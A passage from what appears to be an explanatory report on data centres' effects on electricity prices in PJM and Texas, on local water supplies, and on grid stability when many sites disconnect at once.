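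The forecasts are uncertain because they rest on utilities' estimates of which projects will go ahead. According to Calpine Energy Solutions, PJM expected its peak demand to grow by 5,250 megawatts for 2027/28 and attributed 5,100 of that to data centres. Days after the auction for that year, PJM's executive vice president Stu Bresler said the next forecast could be significantly lower, partly because PJM had begun to vet large projects more strictly. Customers will still pay the auction price, which was based on the older forecast.

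If the data centres never arrive, customers will have paid existing power plants more for the same capacity. Most of the extra money is a transfer to the plants' owners, and Monitoring Analytics calls the process a "massive wealth transfer".

If PJM leaves the data centres out of its forecast and they are built, the grid will be short of power. PJM's auctions have already secured less capacity than it considers necessary. The shortfall was 209 megawatts in the 2026/27 auction, 6,517 megawatts in the next and about 6,800 in the latest. Capacity for 2028/29 exceeds the forecast peak by less than 15%, against a target of 20.6%, according to Power Magazine.

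None of these figures separates language models from other computing. In national forecasts, AI accounts for about four fifths of the growth in US data centres' electricity use between 2024 and 2030. If the share is the same in PJM, and the cost is spread evenly over each megawatt of growth, AI of all kinds accounts for about $17 billion of the $21.3 billion, and language models for an unknown part of that.

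### Why the monitor also reports 9%

In August 2026, the monitor estimated that data centres had contributed only 9% of PJM's wholesale costs so far that year (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*). The total was $56.7 billion, so 9% is about $5.1 billion.

The 38% and the 9% are shares of different totals and cover different years. Capacity made up about a sixth of wholesale costs between January and July 2026, and energy made up most of the rest. The 38% applies to capacity that customers will start paying for in June 2028. In early 2026 they were paying the 2025/26 capacity price, and from June 2026 the 2026/27 price.

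The monitor's own estimates for those two auctions give almost exactly the same $5.1 billion:

5 months × $9.3 billion / 12 + 2 months × $7.3 billion / 12 = $5.1 billion

The match suggests that the 9% includes little or nothing beyond capacity charges. Bowring says that data centres have also raised the cost of energy and transmission, in which case 9% is too low.

The effect on energy prices in PJM may be modest, though. EIA simulated unusually fast growth in data centres and found that wholesale prices in most regions, including PJM, would be only 4% to 5% above its baseline by 2027, according to Energy Central's *Data center demand spike could drive 79% ERCOT North price hike*. PJM has many fossil-fuel plants and can import power from its neighbours. At the average energy price of early 2026, 5% is less than $4 per megawatt-hour, or about 3% of the total wholesale cost.

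### Other explanations for the price jump

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, blame PJM's own calculations. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs and how much it can rely on each plant. They conclude that PJM underestimates what its existing plants can supply by about 4 gigawatts, because turbines produce more power in cold air and owners have made their plants more resistant to frost since a severe storm in 2022. They estimate that correcting this would have cut the cost of the 2025/26 auction by $6.7 billion and that of the next one by $4.9 billion.

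They also object that PJM, unlike every other operator of a capacity market, pays old and new plants the same price. The three work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells access to its rebuilt model and so gains from showing that PJM's version is wrong.

Consumer advocates from Illinois, Maryland and New Jersey instead blamed the auction's rules. In a complaint about the 2025/26 auction, they argued that PJM had left out existing plants and failed to stop large suppliers from using their market power, according to Utility Dive. Maryland's advocate estimated the excess charges at more than $7.6 billion. The monitor partly agreed, describing the results as "significantly affected by flawed market design", Inside Climate News reports.

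For the 2025/26 auction, these estimates add up to more than customers paid:

$9.3 billion (data centres) + $7.6 billion (auction rules) + $6.7 billion (undercounted plants) = $23.6 billion

The auction cost $14.7 billion. The estimates overlap because each shows the effect of changing one factor while the rest stay the same. Supply was so tight that either a few gigawatts less demand or a few gigawatts more supply would have lowered the price sharply. All three estimates could therefore be right, but none measures a single factor's share of responsibility for the cost.

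The undercounting is a weaker explanation for the later auctions. Boswall and colleagues find 3.8 gigawatts of uncounted capacity, which would reduce PJM's shortfall in the latest auction from 6.8 gigawatts to 3 gigawatts.

New Jersey's regulator, where Oxenham and Youchak work, stresses how slowly companies build power plants. By July 2025, PJM had approved more than 46,000 megawatts of projects that companies had not yet built because of slow permits, scarce equipment and changing finances (PJM, 2025). The auction for 2027/28 attracted 774 megawatts from new plants and upgrades, while peak demand was forecast to grow by 5,250 megawatts.

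Oxenham and Youchak find that high prices alone no longer bring in enough supply, partly because an auction guarantees a price for only one year, while a plant needs decades to earn back its cost. They still name data centres as the primary cause of the shortage. The two explanations are compatible because slow construction would do little harm if demand were growing slowly.

### The auction planned for December 2026

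PJM scheduled its next auction, for 2029/30, to open on 9 December 2026. In November consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone the auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast, according to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026). PJM's board refused. On 27 November the consumer advocates for Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio took the request to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity markets.

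The advocates want PJM to buy capacity for data centres in a separate auction, so that households don't pay for projects that may never open. They argue that FERC may be unable to order refunds once the results are final. PJM's lawyers called the proposal a "sweeping change" and argued that data centres are no harder to forecast than other things PJM routinely predicts. The board's chair, Paula Conboy, said the price cap protects customers and leaving out data centres could weaken reliability, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026).

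PJM's comparison with ordinary forecasting errors is not very convincing, because almost all of the forecast growth comes from a single industry. Its argument about reliability is stronger. A separate auction would protect households only if PJM could also refuse or interrupt power to data centres that had not bought enough capacity.

The monitor expects data centres to add $5 billion to $10 billion to the cost of this auction. The price must be between $181.91 and $337.83. If PJM buys about 138,000 megawatts, as it did in July, the auction would cost about $7.9 billion more at the upper limit than at the lower. The upper part of the monitor's range is therefore possible only if, without data centres, PJM would buy much less capacity as well as pay less for it.

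By 7 December PJM had not held the auction. Bidding was due to close on 15 December, with results on 22 December (Liu 2026, *PJM capacity auction opens December 9*). FERC had not ruled on a delay by 4 December, and it gave the parties until 17 December to respond, two days after bidding was due to close. A separate emergency purchase of new supply was also on hold because FERC had approved only part of PJM's plan (Howland 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

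### Texas in 2030

Texas has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), and no capacity auction. Power plants there have to recover their costs by selling energy, so a shortage directly raises energy prices. In the EIA simulation that found an increase of 4% to 5% for PJM, the wholesale price in northern Texas was as much as 79% above its baseline of $47.39 per megawatt-hour.

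Zhou and colleagues modelled 371 existing and planned data centres at their reported locations and assumed that all of them would be running by 2030, at about 90% of their capacity. The data centres have a combined capacity of 38.9 gigawatts, on a grid where other demand varies between 35 and 85 gigawatts. They then calculated the cheapest combination of new plants, batteries and power lines that could meet demand from May to October, and the resulting wholesale price. They did both calculations with and without the data centres, using the weather of each year from 2019 to 2023.

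In a simulation using 2023 weather, data centres raised the average wholesale price from $26.43 to $37.67 per megawatt-hour, an increase of 1.12 cents per kilowatt-hour. In a second model, of the power lines, the grid needed reinforcements costing $32.4 billion, or $2.7 billion a year over 40 years. Texas divides such costs among customers according to their demand at four summer peaks. A household whose demand at those peaks is twice its average would pay another 0.52 cents per kilowatt-hour.

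Together these add up to the main case's 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, 68% of which comes from wholesale prices. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $15 more a month during the peak season. The increase would be about $8 if companies can build gas plants beside the data centres, because less power would then have to travel through crowded lines.

| Assumption | Increase for households (cents per kilowatt-hour) |
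|---|---|
| Main case | 1.64 |
| Weather of other years, 2019–2023 | 1.28 to 2.26 |
| Gas plants beside the data centres | 0.92 |
| Data centres pay nothing towards the new lines | 1.87 |
| Fuel for gas plants costs half as much, or half as much again | 1.11, or 1.56 |
| Lower or higher cost assigned to a blackout | 1.42 to 2.08 |

The treatment of very high prices affects the results more than most of these assumptions. ERCOT limits prices to $5,000 per megawatt-hour, so Zhou and colleagues cap prices at that level. But new plants in their model recover much of their cost in the few hours when prices would go higher. Without the cap, the wholesale increase in 2023 would be 2.4 to 2.7 cents instead of 1.12. When they imitated ERCOT's rule of paying plants extra when reserves run low, the increase was 0.81 cents in 2023 but 2.34 to 2.89 cents in the other four years. The headline figure may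 therefore be too low.

The assumption that developers build every announced project is unrealistic, but building fewer reduces the wholesale price increase less than proportionally. With a quarter of the data centres, the increase is still 0.67 cents, or 60% of the full effect. Once demand exceeds what existing plants can supply, the price must rise enough to pay for a new plant, whether the grid needs ten of them or forty. The cost of new power lines probably depends more on how many projects go ahead.

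The comparison case makes the effect look larger than it is. Zhou and colleagues used historical figures from 2019 to 2023 for all other demand, so their Texas without data centres has no new factories or residents by 2030. If Texas grew, it would need some new power plants and the price would rise even without data centres. About 8 of the 38.9 gigawatts of data-centre demand are also already running, and the historical figures may include some of them. Leaving out these 8 gigawatts reduces the wholesale price increase from 1.12 to 0.77 cents.

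The two models also differ on the cost of new power lines, which is $0.14 billion a year in the first and $2.7 billion in the more detailed one. The first figure is lower partly because that model has only 182 points and leaves out local lines. Still, if lines cost more than the first model assumes, companies would have more reason to build gas plants near the data centres, and the increase might be closer to 0.92 cents.

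Zhou and colleagues checked their price model against actual prices from 2021. The model's average for May to October was $37.50 per megawatt-hour, compared with an actual $37.00, but its daily prices followed the actual ones only loosely. It is therefore better suited to estimating seasonal averages than price spikes. They describe their results as modelled impacts, not forecasts of actual bills.

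### Why past data show lower rates

These results seem to contradict the studies in which data centres lowered household rates, including Watten and colleagues' estimate that households saved about $10 a month. Much of the disagreement arises because those studies' data end before June 2025, when households began to pay PJM's price of $269.92.

The simulations model grids that have run out of spare capacity, which Watten and colleagues warned could reverse the effect. This can happen abruptly, as in the Texas model, where the first quarter of the new demand causes more than half of the increase in wholesale prices.

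The simulations also leave out some of the benefits that the statistical studies capture. Zhou and colleagues count the cost of new power lines but not what data centres pay towards existing ones. If the existing lines cost, for illustration, $5 billion a year, data centres would raise the peak over which Texas spreads that cost from about 83 to 119 gigawatts. The household's charge would then fall by about 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, offsetting a quarter of the 1.64 cents. The monitor's figures for PJM likewise cover capacity costs but not what data centres pay towards the wires.

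In PJM the new costs are large enough to cancel the past saving. Data centres account for up to 64% of the 2025/26 capacity charge. For the household with 2.5 kilowatts of peak demand, that share is as much as $157 a year, or $13 a month.

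## Evidence on water supply near data centres

On hot afternoons, when the grid is busiest, a data centre that evaporates water for cooling needs less electricity than one cooled without evaporation. Evaporative cooling can therefore reduce demand on power plants and lines while increasing demand on the local water supply. The effect on neighbours depends on the cooling method, the water source and the spare capacity of the local water system.

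### How the heat leaves the building

Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, describes cooling as a chain of loops that carry heat from the computers to the outside. In the first loop, air or a liquid flows past the chips and warms up. In many large data centres, it passes the heat to a second loop of water chilled by a large refrigeration machine. The last loop releases the heat outdoors, which is usually where a data centre uses most of its water.

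With evaporative cooling, warm water falls through a cooling tower while air rises through it. Some of the water evaporates and takes the heat with it. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so the operator regularly drains some of it and adds fresh water. In a dry cooler, as in a car radiator, fans blow outside air over sealed pipes and no water evaporates. Some dry coolers also spray water into the incoming air on hot days, so they use little water over a year but a lot on those days.

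Companies often call a data centre "closed-loop", which may mean only that the liquid around the chips recirculates. Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water loop of a 100-megawatt data centre takes at most about 1.5 million litres, roughly what eight US homes use indoors in a year. But the outdoor loop may still evaporate water every hot day. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a new site in Indiana that recirculates the water around its servers but has still reserved 8 million gallons (about 30 million litres) a day. Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, co-wrote both this paper and a 2023 study of AI's water use.

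Dry cooling saves water but uses more electricity. A technology company building in Louisiana states that evaporative cooling will cut its electricity demand there by 25% to 35% at summer peaks. The company has an interest in justifying its water use, but it is well established that evaporative cooling uses less electricity. In Nevada, a data centre that mostly avoids evaporation uses 6% to 10% more electricity over a year, for the same computing, than another that the same company cools with water.

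Masanet expects this trade-off to weaken for AI. Liquid-cooled AI chips can run hot enough to use coolant at 45°C, which a dry cooler can supply even when the outside air is 40°C. However, Han and colleagues estimate that air cooling, which needs lower temperatures, must still remove at least 20% of the heat from liquid-cooled AI racks.

### Water at the site and at the power plant

Power plants need cooling water too, so a full estimate has two parts:

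total water = computers' electricity × on-site rate + whole building's electricity × power-plant rate

Both rates are in litres per kilowatt-hour. Engineers call the on-site rate water usage effectiveness, although a lower number is better. Suppose the computers draw a constant 100 megawatts and the on-site rate is 1 litre:

100,000 kilowatts × 24 hours × 1 litre = 2.4 million litres a day

That is about 634,000 gallons, as much as 2,100 US households use at 300 gallons each. Han and colleagues list five large cloud operators whose on-site rates in 2024 ranged from 0.10 to 1.36 litres. At those rates, the same data centre would use as much water as 210 to 2,900 households.

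The comparison with households also mixes two measures. The on-site rate usually counts water that evaporates, while the 300 gallons is all the water a home takes in, most of which goes back down the drain. City homes consume only 5% to 15% of their water, while data centres typically consume 70% to 90%. If the average household consumes 30 of its 300 gallons, the example data centre consumes as much as 21,000 households. That comparison is the relevant one for a river or aquifer that has to replace the lost water, but pipes and treatment plants have to handle the full intake. If the data centre evaporates 75% of its water, it takes in about 845,000 gallons a day, as much as 2,800 households.

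Masanet found that US studies assume average rates of water use at power plants from 1.11 to 7.6 litres per kilowatt-hour. If the data centre uses 10% more electricity than its computers do, these rates add 2.9 to 20 million litres a day. Part of the spread comes from how studies count evaporation from hydropower reservoirs. Attributing all of it to electricity gives 84 litres per kilowatt-hour. The figure falls to 4.3 after subtracting what would have evaporated before the dam existed and dividing the rest between electricity, irrigation and the reservoir's other uses.

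Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres consumed 17 billion gallons of water on site in 2023 and that generating their electricity consumed another 211 billion, according to *Data Centers and Water* (Cochran, Hildebrand and colleagues, 2026), a draft written to inform Oregon's policymakers. On-site consumption was 5.6 billion gallons in 2014, according to a Congressional Research Service report also titled *Data Centers and Water* (2026). *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that power plants are therefore the bigger problem and that new cooling methods can nearly eliminate on-site use.

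That is a fair description of the national total, but it does not help a town that is short of treated water. Han and colleagues point out that power plants mostly use water that is unfit to drink, so they seldom compete for tap water. If dry cooling saves 1 litre on site and takes an extra 0.1 kilowatt-hours of electricity, power plants consume 0.1 to 0.8 litres more, so total water use still falls.

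Forecasts of water use in 2030 differ even more than those of electricity use. Han and colleagues expect data centres to consume 60 to 110 billion gallons a year on site if the 2024 rates persist, and about half as much if the rates fall by 10% a year. Masanet combines the most extreme assumptions in published US studies and gets a range of 17 billion to 400 billion gallons on site, and a 24-fold range once power plants are included. The low figure is based on a wide shift to advanced liquid cooling, and the high one on most racks remaining air-cooled in buildings that evaporate water. The 2023 estimate is still the laboratory's latest for water, because the 2026 update by Smith and colleagues covers only electricity.

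### Water per prompt

Google measured that a median text prompt to Gemini uses 0.24 watt-hours of energy. At 1 litre of water per kilowatt-hour, that prompt consumes about a quarter of a millilitre on site. Power plants add between 0.3 and 1.8 millilitres, so an estimate that includes them can be about eight times as high as one that doesn't.

A billion prompts a day, at 0.24 millilitres of water each, would consume 240,000 litres at data centres, about as much as 200 households use. Heavy use of a programming agent, at 1.3 kilowatt-hours a day, would consume 1.3 litres at data centres and 1.4 to 10 litres at power plants.

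AI's share of data centres' on-site water use could be higher or lower than its share of their electricity use. In *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*, a brief for the Pacific Institute, a water research group, Cooley and Shimabuku (2026) cite an estimate that AI data centres use 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, five times the 2023 average for all data centres. They attribute the difference to AI servers producing more heat in the same space. But a kilowatt-hour produces the same amount of heat in any rack, so the higher rate must come from how the buildings remove that heat. By contrast, the operator of a large AI data centre in Wisconsin plans to use water only to cool the servers that don't run AI.

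### The hottest day of the year

Water utilities build treatment plants, pumps and pipes to meet demand on the day of highest use, so Han and colleagues focus on the peaking factor, which is water use on that day divided by use on an average day. Most customers, taken as a group, have a peaking factor of 1.5 to 2.5, while data centres typically range from 3 to 10.

The Wisconsin site is expected to use about 23,000 gallons of water on an average day, but its request for the hottest day is 700,000 gallons, about 30 times as much. Over a year it would take in as much water as 77 households. On the peak day it would need as much as 2,300 households use on an average day. The utility must be able to supply that amount even though the site would need cooling water for at most 480 hours a year.

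A technology company's records for its data centres in northern Virginia give similar figures. They averaged 0.14 litres of water per kilowatt-hour over a year, but the company planned for 1.15 litres on the peak day at its Leesburg campus. At those rates, the 100-megawatt example would use 89,000 gallons on an average day and 730,000 on the peak day. The table shows how much spare treatment capacity US water systems had in the latest national survey, from 2006.

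| People served | Average spare capacity (million gallons a day) |
|---|---|
| 3,301–10,000 | 0.68 |
| 10,001–50,000 | 0.84 |
| 50,001–100,000 | 2.48 |
| 100,001–500,000 | 3.86 |
| Over 500,000 | 9.41 |

One such data centre would use nearly all the spare capacity of an average town of 30,000 people. The survey is 20 years old, but Han and colleagues argue that the margins are unlikely to have changed much, because utilities expand in small steps as their populations grow. The table covers only treatment plants, and pipes, pumps or the water source may reach their limits first.

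Dry coolers with a spray can have a higher peaking factor than cooling towers and still put less strain on the pipes, because their peak is lower. Han and colleagues estimate a factor of about 2.2 for a data centre in Phoenix that uses cooling towers all year. If the 100-megawatt example averaged 1 litre per kilowatt-hour with that factor, it would need 1.4 million gallons on its worst day, nearly twice as much as at the Leesburg rates. The peak itself is the useful number for a town, but companies seldom publish it.

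Requests for capacity also overstate actual use. Companies reserve extra water for heatwaves and later growth, and some of it may not be for cooling. One developer's request for 1.2 million gallons a day reportedly led to construction costing more than $100 million in another Wisconsin town. The developer later said the water was for fighting fires. Han and colleagues estimate that US data centres will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity by 2030, or 227 to 604 million if they use water more efficiently each year. New York City uses about 1,000 million gallons a day. The estimates depend on assumed peaking factors because few sites disclose theirs.

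The problem also exists in the United Kingdom, where Thames Water, the country's largest water utility, has reportedly discussed "restricting or reducing or objecting to" data centres' water use in the hottest periods. Han and colleagues do not report that the company has cut anyone's supply.

### Company disclosures and utility bills

Cooley and Shimabuku collected yearly water figures for 65 data centres around the world, mainly from Google's and Microsoft's environmental reports. The median site withdrew 121,000 gallons a day, but the average was 436,000 because a few sites withdrew far more than the rest. The smallest withdrew 270 gallons a day, less than one household uses, and the largest 3.9 million.

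Industry groups often cite a 2024 finding by Virginia's legislative auditor that most data centres use no more water than a large office building. Of the 65 data centres in Cooley and Shimabuku's sample, 91% used more than the average large US office building (18,000 gallons a day) and 72% used more than the average large hospital (74,000 gallons). Both findings may be accurate, because the auditor looked at Virginia, where many data centres use dry cooling, while the sites in the sample belong to big technology companies and are probably larger than most. The figures for offices and hospitals also date from 2012.

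City records show that Google's data centres in The Dalles, an Oregon town of about 16,200 people, used 104 million gallons of water in 2012 and 434 million in 2024 (Ehrlich, *The Dalles’ mayor called OPB’s data center story inaccurate*, Oregon Public Broadcasting, 2026). In 2025 they used nearly 550 million gallons, almost 40% of all the water used in the town (*More Oregon water for Google’s data centers, more concern over secrecy*, OregonLive, 2026).

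The public knows these numbers because of a legal fight. The city sued the newspaper *The Oregonian* to keep them secret, and Google paid for the lawsuit, Fortune (2026) reports. After a settlement, Google said it would stop treating the water use of individual sites as a trade secret, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The city still withholds Google's forecasts of its future use, a reporter who covers the story told the Columbia Journalism Review.

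Fortune reports that Google used 355 million gallons of water in The Dalles in 2021, while Google reports almost 275 million. The figures are compatible if the first is the water the city delivered and the second is the water that evaporated. In that case, 77% of the water would have evaporated, close to the median of 74% in Cooley and Shimabuku's sample.

The Dalles wants to triple the size of its reservoir, which takes water from a river with threatened fish. "Google is really not a factor in this at all," the mayor says in OPB's *As Google’s water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (2026). The town planned a larger reservoir as early as 1991, before Google came, but the new target is 52% above the one in its 2006 plan. Since 2012, the town's population has grown by only 12% while Google's water use has quadrupled. The 2024 plan also allows for an unnamed industrial customer that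 needs a million gallons a day. A retired city official says this is not Google. The records don't show how much of the expansion the town would have needed without Google, or how much of a forecast 99% rise in household water bills by 2036 comes from Google's demand.

Hillsboro, Oregon, is larger than The Dalles and has many data centres. They used about 111 million gallons of water in 2025, or 1.76% of the 6.3 billion gallons the city's system delivered (Hillsboro Water Department, 2026). That is about a fifth of the volume Google used in The Dalles.

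Monthly bills can also show seasonal peaks. Between 2022 and 2025, a data centre in Iowa used 4.3 times as much water in its peak month as in an average one, a far higher ratio than for any of the utility's other large customers. Its winter use is modest, but it was still the utility's largest customer over the whole of 2024 and 2025. The records don't show daily use, so Han and colleagues estimate the peak day by multiplying 4.3 by a standard factor of 1.5.

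### Data centres in dry regions

Nearly a third of US data centres are in areas of high or extremely high water stress, where people already use much of the available water, according to a 2024 study that Cooley and Shimabuku cite. A Bloomberg analysis put the share at two thirds among data centres built or in development since 2022. Cooley and Shimabuku conclude that water has little influence on where companies build.

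These studies count data centres by location and do not measure their water use. A data centre in a desert may use dry cooling and take almost no water from the local supply, while a smaller one in a wet region may evaporate a million gallons on a hot day. In 2019, Phoenix had both a 54-megawatt data centre with dry coolers and a 34.5-megawatt one with cooling towers. Dry places do have less water to spare. More than half of California's urban water suppliers report no surplus over a year, and some of Oregon's data centres are in or near areas where the state restricts groundwater use, as Cochran and colleagues point out.

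### The wells in Newton County

In 2025, the water authority in Newton County, Georgia, east of Atlanta, was asked to supply a new data centre with about 6 million gallons a day and said "we just don't have the water". Meta already has a data centre there that takes about 102,000 gallons a day, or 2% of the county's use, according to WSB-TV. That implies the whole county uses about 5 million gallons a day, less than the amount requested for the new one. Han and colleagues report that upgrades for industry and other growth could raise local water rates by 33% over two years, compared with the usual 2% or so a year.

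The second dispute concerns private wells near Meta's site. Beverly and Jeff Morris live about 1,000 feet away. Tan reported in the New York Times article *Their water taps ran dry when Meta built next door* that sediment clogged their appliances after construction began in 2018, and that their taps had slowed to a trickle within a year. In 2026 they and three other families sued Meta, arguing that clearing trees, blasting and digging disturbed the aquifer and sent silt into their wells (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026).

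The timing fits the families' account, and *Can construction cause sediment to settle in drinking water?*, a fact brief in the Georgia newspaper The Macon Melody, confirms that stormwater runoff can carry loose soil from building sites into private wells. Neither the timing nor the brief shows that this happened to the families' wells. Meta says a study it commissioned found that groundwater flows away from the families' properties, and that the site takes all its water from a local utility. The company has an obvious interest in that result. Its letter in June 2025 said the site was probably not the cause, but a later statement said the site had "no impact". In reply to questions in Congress, the US Environmental Protection Agency said that neither it nor Georgia regulates private wells, so no regulator is responsible for settling the matter.

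Even if the families are right, the cause would be construction work, and building any large warehouse might have had the same effect. The case is therefore weak evidence about cooling water. It is even weaker evidence about language models, because construction began four years before ChatGPT's release and the first such sites in Georgia mainly ran cloud services. In another dispute over water quality, officials in Cheyenne, Wyoming, blame a Meta data centre for contaminating the water system with a rare bacterium, Fortune (2026) reports.

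### Farms, golf courses and town pipes

Companies often reply that data centres use little water compared with farming. Google compares its 2021 water consumption in The Dalles to that of three large cherry farms, and Masanet notes that Google has also compared its company-wide use to that of golf courses. Cochran and colleagues calculate that a Meta data centre in central Oregon consumed about 70 million gallons in 2024, as much as 70 acres of alfalfa.

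This comparison is sound for a state or a river basin, because crops and cooling towers both evaporate most of the water they use. Irrigation accounts for 43% of all the water that Americans withdraw. Where a farm and a town pump from the same aquifer, water saved by one is available to the other. In The Dalles, for example, groundwater levels recovered after an aluminium smelter closed in 2000, and the state's local water official partly credits the closure for this.

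The comparison with farms does not hold within a town's water system. Farms mostly irrigate with untreated water from rivers, canals or their own wells, while US data centres get an estimated 97% of their water from public water systems, according to the Congressional Research Service. If a cherry grower near The Dalles stopped irrigating, more water would stay in the river or the ground, but the town could deliver it on a hot August day only if its treatment plant and pipes had spare capacity.

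## Case reports of strain on local grids and communities

On the evening of 10 July 2024, data centres in Northern Virginia cut their demand on the grid by about 1,500 megawatts in under 90 seconds. Grid operators had long planned for the sudden loss of a large power plant, but not for so many customers disconnecting at once.

A well-documented incident can establish that a mechanism is real, but not how common the problem is. Engineers and reporters write up the places where something went wrong, and few people investigate towns where a data centre opened without problems.

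### Northern Virginia in July 2024

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces grid reliability rules, investigated the event. According to its *Incident Review*, a device that protects a transmission line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Automatic switches disconnected the line within a fraction of a second. They then tried several times to reconnect it, because many faults, such as a branch touching a wire, clear by themselves. This one did not, so each attempt caused another short circuit.

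Nearby customers experienced six voltage dips over 82 seconds. The voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal, but the longest dip lasted 66 milliseconds and all six together lasted about a third of a second. The data centres' own controls disconnected them, not the utility's equipment.

A data centre protects its computers with batteries or a heavy spinning wheel, which take over when the voltage drops. Many battery systems return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Systems with a wheel start a diesel engine and usually stay off the grid until somebody switches them back by hand. Some data centres also move to backup power and stay there after a set number of voltage dips, typically three within a minute.

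About 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. The timing and the data centre owners' accounts to investigators make the cause unusually well established. The loss resulted from the combination of the utility's repeated attempts to restore the line and the data centres' practice of counting dips, each of which was reasonable alone.

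Bauer (2025) reports in *Data Center Event* that the load was spread over about 60 connection points, none of which lost more than 85 megawatts. Losing one such site would barely affect the grid. The danger came from many sites using similar settings and reacting to the same dips. A cautious setting protects the owner's computers, but everyone connected to the grid bears the risk of a large simultaneous loss.

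NERC found no significant operating problems that evening. It found that all the lost load was from data centres, but did not break this down by type of computing. If AI's share matched EPRI's upper estimate of 25% for US data centres in 2024, AI would account for about 375 of the 1,500 megawatts, and language models for less.

### How a sudden loss of demand can harm other users

Power plants have to produce as much electricity as customers use at every moment. The large generators on a US grid turn in step, at a speed that keeps the current alternating 60 times a second (60 hertz). When a large group of customers suddenly disconnects, the plants briefly produce too much, and the generators speed up.

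When a grid has too much power, plants reduce their output, but those already running at their minimum can't go lower. If the frequency rises too far, protective equipment disconnects some plants to prevent damage. The grid can then have too little power, and the operator may have to cut off households.

A sudden loss of demand also raises voltage, because lines that carry less power need less support. Operators hold up the voltage on busy lines with devices called capacitor banks, which push it too high when demand drops until someone switches them off. High voltage can damage equipment and cause more customers to disconnect.

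A third danger is that the disconnected data centres may all reconnect at once. If 1,500 megawatts of them do, the grid needs the output of a large power station within seconds. NERC therefore advises operators to agree in advance on how quickly large customers may reconnect.

Other customers can also pay for the risk that data centres will disconnect, even when they don't. Gravois explains in *Engaging with Large Loads* that the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has lowered the amount of power it allows over certain groups of lines. Suppose plants in one region produce 5,000 megawatts, data centres there use 2,000, and the other 3,000 leave over lines that can carry 4,000. If the data centres disconnected, all 5,000 megawatts would flow onto those lines. To prevent an overload, the operator has to limit the plants to 4,000 megawatts at all times and replace the missing 1,000 with power from elsewhere,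 which may cost more.

### Larger losses in 2025 and 2026

The table includes a Texas event from 2022 that mainly involved other industries, because it came closest to the chain of failures described above.

| Date | Place | Demand lost | Who left | Highest frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 December 2022 | West Texas | 1,560 MW | Hundreds of customers, with oil and gas sites the largest group | 60.235 Hz |
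| 10 July 2024 | Northern Virginia | About 1,500 MW | Data centres | 60.047 Hz |
| 17 February 2025 | Virginia | About 1,500 MW | Data centres | — |
| 22 July 2026 | Northern Virginia | About 3,800 MW | Data centres | 60.092 Hz |

The February 2025 figure comes from PJM. Utility Dive reports that NERC put a loss that month at 1,800 megawatts, probably in the same event. The American Public Power Association reports that data centres dropped more than 1,000 megawatts twice during 2025 and more than 100 megawatts many times.

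The loss in July 2026 was the largest PJM has experienced. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from PJM and the utility Dominion. At 7:56 in the morning a wire pulled loose from its fitting, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the fitting overheat. As in 2024, automatic switches tried to restore the line, and 24 seconds after the first fault, data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts disconnected from the grid.

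Another 1,099 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid about a minute later. PJM attributes this second loss to high voltage caused by the first, which would make it a small chain reaction. Dominion's timeline shows two more failed attempts to reconnect the line in the 15 seconds before the second loss, so further voltage dips may have contributed.

Demand in Dominion's area fell by 22% in about a minute, but by less than 4% across PJM. PJM's operators restored the balance within nine minutes by reducing power plants' output. The data centres reconnected within half an hour, and PJM reports no significant effect on reliability. The chair of its operating committee, Emanuel Bernabeu, said of the data centres that "we feel they are disconnecting too early". Their owners have reason to be cautious, since an outage can interrupt thousands of customers' work, but the drop in demand in 2026 was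 about two and a half times as large as the one in 2024.

### Why Texas has less room for error

The same loss of demand raises the frequency more on a smaller grid. Virginia belongs to a network that covers most of eastern North America, while Texas runs its own. In the 2022 event, the frequency in Texas rose by 0.15 hertz for each 1,000 megawatts lost, about six times as much as in Virginia in 2026. Gravois (2025) reports in *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024* that power plants producing 112 megawatts disconnected during the Texas event.

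The 2022 event began with several short circuits, the last of which took much longer than usual to clear because a switch was broken. Customers of every kind lost power or cut back, and large computing sites accounted for only about 162 megawatts of the 1,560-megawatt drop in demand. ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025) says that computing sites often drop out during ordinary faults, which the grid clears within 4 to 7 cycles (roughly a tenth of a second), while other large customers typically stay connected.

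Gravois found 24 events in Texas between November 2023 and early 2025 in which power use at large computing sites, all of them cryptocurrency mines, fell by 102 to 432 megawatts. Mining machines tend to stop when the voltage falls below about 75% of normal, whereas data centres switch to backup power. ERCOT had not identified any such drop at an ordinary data centre in Texas, but it couldn't tell whether the data centres had stayed connected or it had missed the drops. The Texas events are therefore only indirect evidence about language models.

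ERCOT is worried about the sites still to come. In *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads*, Cheng (2026) simulated short circuits at 147 points on the grid, with about 20,000 megawatts of large customers connected. Four groups of sites could each cut their demand by 5,400 to 6,000 megawatts after one fault, against a limit of 3,200. None of the groups yet uses as much as 3,200 megawatts, so the danger depends on how quickly the sites grow.

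The limit depends on how far power plants can reduce their output, which varies by hour. ERCOT's early studies used conditions at 2:47 a.m. one day in March 2024, when plants had the least room to do so of any case it had found. On a hot afternoon, with many plants running well above their minimum, the grid could absorb a larger loss of demand.

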